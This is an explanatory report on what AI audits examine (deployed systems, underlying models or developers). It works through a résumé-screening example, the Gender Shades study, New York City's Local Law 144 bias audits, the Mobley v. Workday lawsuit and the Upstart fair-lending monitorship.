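# What an AI audit examines: the deployed system, the underlying model or the developer

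## The three things an AI audit can examine

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of an organisation responsible for one, against stated expectations, intended to hold someone accountable for the result. Academics, journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies all carry out audits, some at the request of the company concerned and some against its wishes. The term comes from financial accounting, but AI audits examine a much wider range of things than financial audits do. One auditor might count how many women an employer's hiring software rejected. Another might test whether a newly trained language model outputs personal data from its training text, and a third might interview managers at the company that trained it. All three are AI audits, but the first reaches conclusions about a workplace, the second about a piece of software and the third about a company.

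*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit by four conditions. The assessor must be separate from the team that engineered the system, though both may work for the same company. The assessment must have an identified target. The assessor must judge that target against explicit expectations, whether in a statute, a numerical threshold or a list of principles. Finally, the audit must serve accountability, meaning its results should inform a judgement with consequences.

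Birhane and colleagues use "identified target" to mean something concrete. A paper about fairness in general does not count, and neither does a test of a toy model that researchers trained to make a point. An openly available component may stand in for a product that outsiders cannot inspect. For example, researchers audited Proctorio, a commercial exam-monitoring program, by testing OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it. The definition does not restrict the type of target, so a risk score in a courtroom, a recommendation feed and a large language model all qualify, provided the auditor names the specific one.

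Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and most of them examined a particular product, model or algorithm, typically one already in use. Smaller groups of studies examined training datasets or the settings in which systems operate, such as child welfare agencies, where researchers ran workshops with caseworkers and families. The survey puts products, models and algorithms into one category because auditors use similar methods on all of them. This is a sensible way to sort papers, but it is less helpful to someone reading an audit's conclusion, because a test of a language model and a test of a hiring tool built on that model can use the same prompts and still support different claims.

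### One rejected application

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model that can draft letters, write code or summarise a document. A vendor uses it to build a résumé screener, a program that sends each résumé to the model with a set of instructions and turns the reply into a score from 0 to 100. An employer buys the screener, sets a cut-off and rejects every applicant who scores below it.

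By the time the developer releases the model, it has settled the training data, the training method and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), but not what people will use the model for. The developer also holds nearly all the evidence about this stage: the data, the weights, its internal test results, and the record of how its staff decided the model was ready.

The vendor chooses the instructions, which parts of the résumé the model reads, and the scoring scale. It may also train the model further on its own examples. It can show an auditor all of this, and perhaps a log of past scores. But if it rents the model over the internet, it doesn't have the weights and may know little about the training data.

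The employer decides on the job description, where to advertise, the cut-off score, and whether a person reads the applications that fall below it. It has the applications, the decisions, and any data it collects on applicants' sex and ethnicity. It probably cannot explain why a given résumé scored 58.

The cut-off alone can change what an auditor finds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. Fifty men and 45 women score at least 60, while 20 men and 10 women score at least 80. Women pass at 90% of the men's rate if the cut-off is 60, but at 50% of it if the cut-off is 80. The model, the screener and the applicants are the same in both cases, and an auditor could not tell from the weights which cut-off the employer had picked.

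An auditor can therefore examine any of three things. The deployed system is the model together with the software, settings, data and human procedures that one organisation uses for one purpose, here the employer's screening of applicants. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools start with the deployed system. The underlying model is the general-purpose model before any vendor or employer has done anything with it. The developer is the company that trained the model, including its staff, its procedures and its own internal uses of AI. Each audit can produce a finding that does not imply the others. An auditor of the deployed system might find that this employer's process passed women at half the rate of men. An auditor of the model might find that it scores otherwise identical résumés differently when the name changes, and an auditor of the developer might find that nobody there had the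 job of checking for this.

### The blueprint of 2023

In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) proposed a scheme that covers most of this chain. They observed that earlier procedures mostly checked one application against the requirements of one sector, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. That approach works poorly when one company trains a model and many others adapt it, because a problem in the training data can pass into many products whose makers had no part in collecting the data. Auditing only the model is also inadequate, because its risks depend on a context of use that does not exist yet. Their scheme therefore has three levels, governance, model and application audits, with results passing between them.

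A governance audit examines the developer as an organisation. The auditor reviews whether the company's management structures and quality controls can catch risks specific to language models. The auditor also creates an audit trail, a chronological record of the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests, and maps who inside the company is responsible for what, so that someone can be held accountable for a later failure. This work needs deeper access than any other level of audit, including access to facilities, documents, staff and training data, usually under non-disclosure agreements. The main output is a full report to the company's management and directors, which the company does not normally publish. Extracts can go to law enforcers and to firms that build on the model.

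A model audit comes after initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. The auditor looks for the model's limitations, partly so that the developer can redesign or retrain it and partly so that outsiders know what they are buying. Testing something with no fixed purpose is awkward, and Mökander and colleagues see two ways to do it. The auditor can examine properties that belong to the model whatever its use, such as gaps in its training data, or can test it on many plausible uses and combine the results with some weighting. They suggest at least four characteristics to measure:

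- performance across a range of tasks
- robustness, meaning how the model copes with unexpected or hostile input
- information security, meaning how hard it is to extract training data from the model
- truthfulness

To audit a model, the auditor must be able to change its parameters and review how the developer trained it, but does not need access to the company's internal processes. The audit produces a report on the model's properties and limits, though even as a description of the model alone, the report is incomplete. For example, Mökander and colleagues recommend a test called TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions across 38 domains, but they caution that a model with a high score may still be untruthful in a specialised field.

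Application audits examine products and services built on the model. The functionality part checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it fits the uses the developer intended for the model. The impact part covers only how the outputs affect users, different groups and the environment, regardless of the product's purpose or design. This requires tests before launch and monitoring afterwards, because people and software adjust to each other in ways that no one can fully predict. Auditors often need access only to inputs and outputs. Mökander and colleagues want the results published, at least in summary. They would make governance and model audits obligatory for every developer that designs and distributes language models, but would use application audits more selectively.

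The results of an audit at one level are useful at the others. Suppose a model auditor reports that the model summarises unconventional career histories poorly. The application auditor then checks whether the vendor designed the screener to allow for that weakness. Once the screener is in use, the logs from the application audit show what happened to applicants with such histories, and the developer uses the logs to revise the model and its model card, which describes the model's properties and limits. The governance auditor checks whether the developer has a procedure for receiving the logs and acting on them. This process requires records to pass from the employer to the vendor to the developer, and each may have commercial or legal reasons to withhold them. Mökander and colleagues suggest that developers could make application audits a condition of access to the model, which would at least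 give the vendor a reason to cooperate.

The levels of audit differ most in how they address discrimination. Mökander and colleagues think a governance audit can act directly on some other risks. Reviewing licence terms and access controls helps to prevent malicious use, and reviewing how the company gathered and protected its training data helps to prevent leaks of personal information. A governance audit affects discrimination only indirectly, by making the model's limits and intended purposes more transparent to people further down the chain, who then have to use that knowledge. A model audit gets somewhat closer, because it can detect biased training data, which is a root cause. But what counts as unjust discrimination varies with the setting and the jurisdiction, so Mökander and colleagues assign the question mainly to application audits. The cut-off example supports them, because if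 half the disparity in a hiring process comes from a cut-off that the employer set, an auditor can't discover this by examining the developer.

Mökander and colleagues based the scheme on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers, but they did not test it on a company. They acknowledge two weak points in its structure. The first is that the kinds of audit overlap, and the boundaries between them could be drawn elsewhere. For example, collecting training data is an organisational practice, so it falls within a governance audit, but the data's biases become properties of the model, so the data also falls within a model audit. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) repeat this caveat in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, which extends the scheme to systems that produce images, audio and code.

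The other weak point is that no level of the scheme covers the vendor as a company. An auditor can examine the résumé screener in an application audit, but not how the vendor tests a new version, who handles complaints, or what it tells employers about cut-offs. Mökander and colleagues considered adding governance audits for such downstream developers but decided against it because too many scattered firms build on language models for anyone to audit them all. That judgement about feasibility is hard to fault, but it leaves the middle of the chain, where someone decides what a hiring score means, with less scrutiny than either end.

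### Why auditors start from different ends

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the choice of what to audit partly to field experiments in the social sciences. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. The pattern of replies was the evidence, so the researchers did not need to see how employers made their decisions. Much of this research was activist, intended to expose an injustice and provoke a response.

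Other investigators have audited software for the same purpose. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS and reported that it was biased against defendants of colour. Auditors in this tradition, whom this report calls accountability auditors, start with people a system has already affected, so they mostly want to examine systems in use.

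Frontier auditors, who are concerned with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, usually cannot begin with the deployed system. Just before its release, such a model has no users outside the company, and nobody has a list of what people will do with it. At that point, an auditor can examine the model or how the company works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies as a whole, argues in part that, other things being equal, the most capable systems are the least understood because they are new.

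Auditing an organisation is a much older idea than auditing a model. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to investors. Industrial safety auditors later came to examine an organisation's culture as well as its equipment because, as Mökander notes, most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling rather than broken components. He adds that researchers who test AI systems' outputs and researchers who assess companies' quality management seldom talk to each other.

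### *Gender Shades*, an audit with no deployment

The division is only a tendency. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the works that established accountability auditing, does not fit it. It tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a face in a photograph as male or female, but it did not examine any organisation's use of them. Each company sold its classifier as a component for other firms to put into their own programs. The classifiers were narrower than a language model but, like one, were upstream of any particular use.

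Existing collections of test photographs consisted mainly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin type of each person on a standard six-point scale. The researchers then ran the portraits through the three services in April and May 2017 and compared error rates, in per cent:

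| Classifier | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company that published only the first column could have presented its product as ready to sell. Differences between the photographs might have explained the higher error rates for darker-skinned women, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on only the South African portraits, which were good quality and included a wide range of skin types. Darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates, between 23.8% and 36.0%, and Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on anyone else.

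Working from outside limited what Buolamwini and Gebru could explain. The companies did not disclose their training data, so they could only suggest that it had contained few faces like the misclassified ones. They also could not vary the threshold at which each service turned a probability into the label "female" or "male", because the companies did not let customers change it. In the hiring example the employer makes that kind of choice, but here the seller had already made it, so Buolamwini and Gebru were auditing a model together with one product decision and could not separate the two from outside.

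The study also could not show how many people the errors harmed, because that depends on whose faces a customer's camera records and what the customer does with the label. Buolamwini and Gebru expected error rates to be higher on everyday photographs than on posed portraits, but left that for others to test.

According to Mökander and colleagues, the companies improved their classifiers quickly once the results were out, which suggests that the fault lay in poor risk management rather than in the limits of the technology. They use this as an argument for governance audits. That is slightly at odds with their view that such audits address discrimination only indirectly, since an auditor inside one of these companies might have noticed before release that no one was measuring errors by skin type and sex together. But the auditor would have found only that the test was missing, and someone would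 still have had to run it to find the 34.7% error rate.

The pressure from *Gender Shades* may not have reached companies that the audit left out. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up study, added Amazon and Kairos, and both performed significantly worse than the three companies *Gender Shades* had named. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.37% for Amazon and 22.50% for Kairos. *Gender Shades* had not measured either company, so the gap may partly reflect a worse starting point.

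## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Auditors working under New York City's Local Law 144 mostly use records of people who applied for real jobs, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru tested classifiers on photographs of politicians who had no connection with the products. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, becoming the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool to assess candidates for hiring or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the latest audit and tell candidates who live in the city that they use the tool.

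### When a hiring tool falls under the law

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets three conditions for a tool to be covered. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. It must help an employer make employment decisions, which include early screening as well as the final choice. It must also "substantially assist" or replace a person's discretion.

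The city's rules define that last condition narrowly. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), lists three ways to meet it: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment.

Whether New York City's law requires an audit depends on what the employer does with the software. Suppose two employers rent the same résumé screener with the same settings. One rejects everybody who scores below 60, while the other shows the score to a recruiter, who gives more weight to work experience than to the score. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the screener produces identical scores for both. An auditor under this law therefore examines a deployed system, and whether an audit is required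 depends on how the employer describes its own procedure.

The "substantially assist" condition was contentious from the start. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules and interviewed 16 people who worked on the audits or knew the system well. Civil society groups asked the city to delete the phrase because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, while industry groups asked to keep it. Interviewees who knew how the city drafted the law said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition.

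The employer, not the vendor that built the tool, is responsible for making sure that an audit takes place. One reason is jurisdiction, since few vendors have their headquarters in New York City. Another is that American employment law mostly regulates whoever decides to hire or reject someone. However, the vendor may commission an independent audit of its own tool and collect its customers' data for it, so the vendor is often best able to get the audit done.

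### Calculating the impact ratio

The auditor normally starts with historical data, meaning records from an employer's actual use of the tool. The auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of candidates who moved to the next stage, for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 40% of white men move forward, the highest rate of any group, and 30% of Black women do, the impact ratio for Black women is 0.75.

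Some tools score candidates without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor can use a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all candidates. This makes different tools easier to compare, but it may remove the employer's cut-off from the calculation. In the earlier example of the résumé screener, 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women scored at least 60. Those 95 people and the next five highest scorers make up the top half. If the next five are all men, 55 men and 45 women score above the median and the ratio is 0.82. If they are all women, the ratio is 1.00. But with the employer's cut-off at 80, women passed at half the men's rate. An auditor who used the scoring rate would therefore publish a ratio between 0.82 and 1.00 for a process whose actual ratio was 0.50.

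Readers of these audits usually compare the ratios with 0.8. That threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in federal guidance on employee selection, under which a lower ratio is a reason to investigate further. The rule is only a rough guide, because an employer may be able to justify a ratio of 0.7, and one with a ratio of 0.9 may still be discriminating. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and, according to the department's guide, does not require "any specific actions" in response to an audit. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

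The guide also lets an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is meant to avoid unstable figures from a handful of people, but a percentage cutoff can also exclude groups large enough to give a reliable selection rate, such as 1,500 people in a dataset of 100,000 candidates.

### What happens when employers pool their data

A small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit. The law lets the auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

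Pooling can remove a disparity from view. In this invented example, employer B has nine times as many applicants as employer A:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 0.96 |

Employer A contributed its data, so it may post the pooled result on its website. A woman thinking of applying there would see a ratio of 0.96, even though women there pass at half the rate of men.

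Pooling data from several employers can also make a tool look far worse than it was at any of them. Suppose a hospital selects 10% of its 900 female and 100 male applicants, while a warehouse selects 50% of its 100 female and 900 male applicants. Each selects women and men at the same rate, but together they select 140 of 1,000 women and 460 of 1,000 men, for a ratio of 0.30. The pooled ratio is low because most of the women applied to the hospital, which selected a smaller share of its applicants.

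Pooling employers' data is still defensible if the audit is meant to test whether the tool tends to favour one group wherever it is used. It also provides more data on small groups. But a pooled audit examines the vendor's product rather than one employer's deployed system, so an applicant who wants to know about one employer needs that employer's own figures.

If the historical data are insufficient, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has set no requirements for test data, but the published summary must explain why the auditor used them and where they came from. Such an audit is less tied to the employer's use of the tool and more like the bias tests that researchers run on language models alone.

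### Why silence was not a violation

In *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute tried to measure compliance soon after enforcement began. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as though looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They looked for the two disclosures the law requires, an audit report and a notice that the employer uses a tool. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with job openings in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

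These are low numbers, but the researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is out of scope.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one to finish.
- It has an audit and has chosen not to publish it.
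- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It has published the document somewhere that is hard to find.

An employer that has not published a report may be acting lawfully or breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied, but they could not calculate a compliance rate because they did not know how many employers the law covered. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the share that published reports, 5%, may not be typical of New York employers.

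Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which suggests how much the definition limited the law's reach. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. That might count as a success for the law, but applicants would benefit only if the people who replaced the tools were less biased.

The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that in their experience many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The Cornell researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though they could not establish why. This evidence is consistent with employers publishing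 favourable audits and withholding the rest, but does not prove that they do so.

Employers also have a financial incentive to withhold poor results. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation at $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit may cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would give the plaintiffs evidence that is otherwise hard to get. The law requires employers to produce this evidence but does not protect them from the consequences. The law's lack of a central register is one of its plainer faults, because employers post the reports only on their own websites, which makes withholding harder to detect.

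### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the enforcement system was ineffective. They had tested the city's 311 hotline by phoning in complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

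The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the audits' quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The city had not used its own workbook for such reviews or asked its technology office to help judge potential violations.

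The gap between one and 17 is embarrassing for the department, but the 32 companies were a favourable group. Timko and Schmidt explain that the companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of those with published audits. The state auditors' count therefore covers only employers that had at least tried to comply in public. It does not show how many of the employers that published no audit should have had one, which was the larger uncertainty in *Null Compliance*.

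The Cornell researchers wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city seldom attempts it. If the Comptroller's staff are right, the department could have investigated some of the silence from employers that the Cornell researchers could not explain, for instance by asking an employer to demonstrate its software.

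The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the complaint process, track the yearly audits and use interviews and demonstrations where appropriate. But it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had identified. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described the city's enforcement as quiet and treated a stricter approach as a future possibility. Lawyers and consultants who advise employers have some commercial interest in warning of a crackdown, so the fact that they have not reported one is mild evidence that none has happened. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council ordered a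 study of how such tools affect employees.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's Local Law 144 but requires written notices instead of bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect. This addresses an odd feature of the New York law, that a bad audit result has no consequence of its own, but someone still has to measure the discriminatory effect.

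### How auditors get the data

An impact ratio is easy to calculate, and the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed spent more effort getting the data for it. The employer hires the auditor and is legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records. One auditor described the vendor as the "only adversarial or third party" in the work and had to press it hard for data. Others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors made data harder to get. Even a cooperative vendor may give the auditor only a limited view of a database.

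Some employers also supplied little data until the first results suggested a problem, and then opened their records. Others had not collected applicants' sex or ethnicity because they considered the information sensitive, and they argued that without it the tool could not be biased. But a program can reject women more often even if it has no data on sex. For example, it may score applicants lower for attending a women's college or having a gap in employment. Without data on applicants' sex, the auditor cannot measure the bias.

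The city prohibits auditors from guessing applicants' missing demographic information, but some do so anyway, for example by inferring ethnicity from names. Groves and colleagues heard of a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male. A ratio calculated from that assumption gives no information about the people who applied.

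The choice of records also leaves room for manipulation. The department does not prescribe a period or region, and asks only that the summary explain any limits on the data. One auditor said a dishonest colleague could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The same auditor argued that the rule for choosing the comparison group undermines the statistical test. Analysts traditionally decide which groups to compare before looking at the data, but this law uses whichever group turns out to have the highest rate. The objection has some force, because the highest of several noisy rates is probably high partly by luck.

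Auditors also disagreed about how closely they could work with the client. The department's guide excludes anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, who was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, or who has a financial interest in either company. Interviewees nonetheless reported that some employers had conducted early audits in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough. One auditor said that working closely with clients on their record-keeping allowed a better audit. Others thought that an independent auditor could not also advise the client on fixing problems, so some of them declined to call their own services auditing.

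Some auditors do much more than the law requires. BABL AI, an auditing firm, performs what it calls a criterion audit, which covers governance and risk assessment as well as the impact ratios. It checks who in the organisation is answerable for bias in the tool, and whether the organisation has worked out how the tool might disadvantage people. These checks add part of a company audit to the audit of a hiring tool, and they can give a reader some idea of whether anyone will act on an impact ratio of 0.7. But an employer can satisfy the law with the ratios alone, so it has little legal reason to pay for the rest.

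### *Mobley v. Workday* and the tool as a common object

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use a vendor's tool, whereas *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, is against the vendor rather than the employers. Workday sells software that companies use to manage their staff and hiring. It processed almost one million job applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, though not every customer uses its AI features. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday, and all of them rejected him, some within hours. He sued Workday in February 2023.

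Workday replied that it supplies software and does not decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, partly on the theory that a vendor could be acting as the employers' "agent", according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claim that the software had an unequal effect, which plaintiffs can pursue without proving intent.

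In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have done so. They applied for different jobs at different employers, but the employers all used Workday. To belong to the group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). For the purpose of notifying people and letting them join, the court treated Workday's features as a single tool across many employers.

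Lin took a similar view of geography in June 2026. Workday argued that California's employment law should not cover applicants outside California seeking jobs outside California. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that she let those claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday had designed, trained and operated the tools from California. On this reasoning, where the vendor runs the software can matter more than where the employer is.

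The court has not decided whether the case can go to trial in that form. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes that could include millions of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday gave its customers the same screening architecture, so a court can decide for all applicants at once whether it produces unequal results. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and also asked Lin to dissolve the age group. Lin has set a hearing for 9 March 2027.

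Workday mainly argues that there is no single tool. The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch searches for past applicants whom a recruiter might consider again. Workday says that two companies built them with different training data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It adds that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that any of the features assessed them. The court has not ruled on these claims.

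The dispute is relevant to the city's pooled audits, in which a vendor combines data from its customers. Pooling assumes that the tool is similar enough at each employer for a single ratio to be meaningful, which is close to what the plaintiffs are arguing. If configurations vary as much as Workday says, pooled ratios are hard to interpret. A vendor could consistently defend pooling and oppose a class action, because the legal standard for a class action is more demanding than the standard for publishing a statistic. But it would have to explain why the differences between employers matter for the class action and not for the audit.

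Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable objection to inferring bias from rejections alone, but it is weak evidence that the features have no effect, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected whatever software the employer used. Measuring an effect requires the selection rates of all applicants, including those who succeeded.

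Even those rates might not settle the age claim. Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse the age question. The New York audits would not help either, since the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. The law may not apply to Fetch at all. The department's guide exempts tools that search a bank of résumés for people who have not applied for the job, and Fetch seems to do this.

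### Applicants, causes and versions

If an employer contributes complete records and the auditor analyses them separately, the resulting ratio describes what happened to actual applicants under that employer's job descriptions, settings and cut-off, which no laboratory test does. The selection rates will reflect a disparity that arises only from a combination of factors, such as a harmless-looking score and an unusually high threshold.

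The audit's selection rates cover only people who applied. Suppose an employer's advertising reaches mostly men, so that 200 men and 20 women apply. If the tool passes half of each group, the impact ratio is 1.00, but the employer has 100 men and 10 women to interview. The law does not require an audit of software that an employer uses only to conduct outreach or invite applications, so the cause of this imbalance can fall entirely outside the audit.

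The ratio also cannot show what caused a disparity. If women pass at half the rate of men, the underlying model may be scoring their résumés lower, or the vendor's instructions may favor uninterrupted employment. The employer may have set a needlessly high cut-off, or the men who applied may have had more relevant experience. The remedy, if one is needed, depends on the cause. An auditor who has the scores could recalculate the pass rates at several cut-offs, but testing the model or the instructions requires access that neither the employer nor its auditor normally has.

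An audit remains valid for a year, and the department's guide makes no separate provision for changes to the tool. Suppose an auditor finishes in January, using the previous year's records, and the vendor moves the screener to a new underlying model in March. The employer can keep the January ratios on its website until the following January, even though the model that produced them is no longer in use. The next audit may combine two months of results from the old model with ten from the new one in a single figure.

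## The fair-lending monitorship of Upstart

The law firm Relman Colfax reviewed Upstart, an American company whose software approves and prices personal loans for banks. Working with a machine-learning firm and a statistician, it tested both Upstart's model and the results, and it built alternative versions of the model to find out whether a disparity could be avoided. Its access was much broader than that of a New York hiring auditor, who may see little more than a record of who passed.

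The review grew out of a dispute over Upstart's use of data on applicants' education. The company considers this data alongside credit records, partly to reach people with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart and the Center signed an agreement with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointing Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Under the agreement, the firm chose the tests itself after consulting the parties (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

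Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) is the first of four reports with that title. It sets out the law and the dispute. The second (November 2021) and third (September 2022) describe the tests, and the fourth (March 2024) explains where the parties failed to agree.

Before the tests began, Upstart changed the model to group colleges by graduates' income instead of students' average admission-test scores. It also adjusted the income figures for more than 400 colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model now treats them as earning 10% more than the average for all colleges. The monitor tested only the revised model and did not measure the effect of the changes, so the review neither confirmed nor refuted the complaint that led to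 it.

### How an application becomes an offer

Upstart first checks each applicant against its partner banks' minimum requirements, such as a credit score or no recent bankruptcy. If the applicant meets at least one bank's requirements, Upstart's machine-learning model predicts how likely they are to default or to repay early. A pricing program turns these predictions into an annual interest rate. An approval program then compares that rate with the highest rate each eligible bank accepts, and declines the applicant if it is too high for all of them.

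American credit law prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment includes using race, or a close substitute for it, as an input to a credit model. Disparate impact can occur without any such input or any intent to discriminate. A lender may be liable for it if its model disadvantages a protected group and either serves no legitimate business need or could be replaced by a less discriminatory model that serves the need as well. The monitor assumed that predicting default and early repayment was a legitimate need, and concentrated on whether the model produced disparities and whether less discriminatory alternatives existed.

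### Estimating race from names and addresses

Outside mortgage lending, American lenders usually do not know their applicants' race. Upstart therefore supplied the estimates it uses for its own tests, which combine a person's surname with where they live to give the probability that they belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. The monitor divided each applicant among the groups in those proportions, so someone with a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white counted as half an applicant in each group.

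In an invented example with three applicants, Upstart declines the first, who has an 80% probability of being Black and a 20% probability of being white. It approves the second, at 50% and 50%, and the third, at 10% and 90%. The probabilities add up to 1.4 Black applicants, of whom Upstart approves 0.6, and 1.6 white applicants, of whom it approves 1.4. The estimated approval rates are 43% for Black applicants and 88% for white applicants.

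New York City forbids such estimates in its hiring audits. The monitor's method is more careful than assigning each person to the most likely group, but it still counts part of many white applicants' results towards the Black approval rate, and vice versa, which can hide part of a real gap between the groups. The estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use, so the monitor could not test for disparities affecting them. The monitor estimated sex from first names and took age from dates of birth.

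### Measuring approvals and prices

For approvals, the monitor used a version of the impact ratio that compared each racial group with non-Hispanic white applicants instead of the group with the highest approval rate. It investigated further if a ratio was both statistically significant and below 0.90. Relman Colfax justified using a stricter threshold than the usual 0.80 partly by arguing that a lender can change an automated model and measure the effect, which is much harder with most hiring procedures.

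To compare prices, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary among all applicants. A result above 0.30 called for investigation. If Black applicants' average rate were 22%, white applicants' 20% and the standard deviation 8 percentage points, the result would be 0.25. That would be below the threshold, even though borrowers would notice a two-point difference in interest.

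The monitor did not adjust for creditworthiness at this stage, even though a gap might reflect real differences in credit history. It wanted to know whether another model could predict risk as well with a smaller gap, and adjusting for the present model's criteria would have meant assuming that none could.

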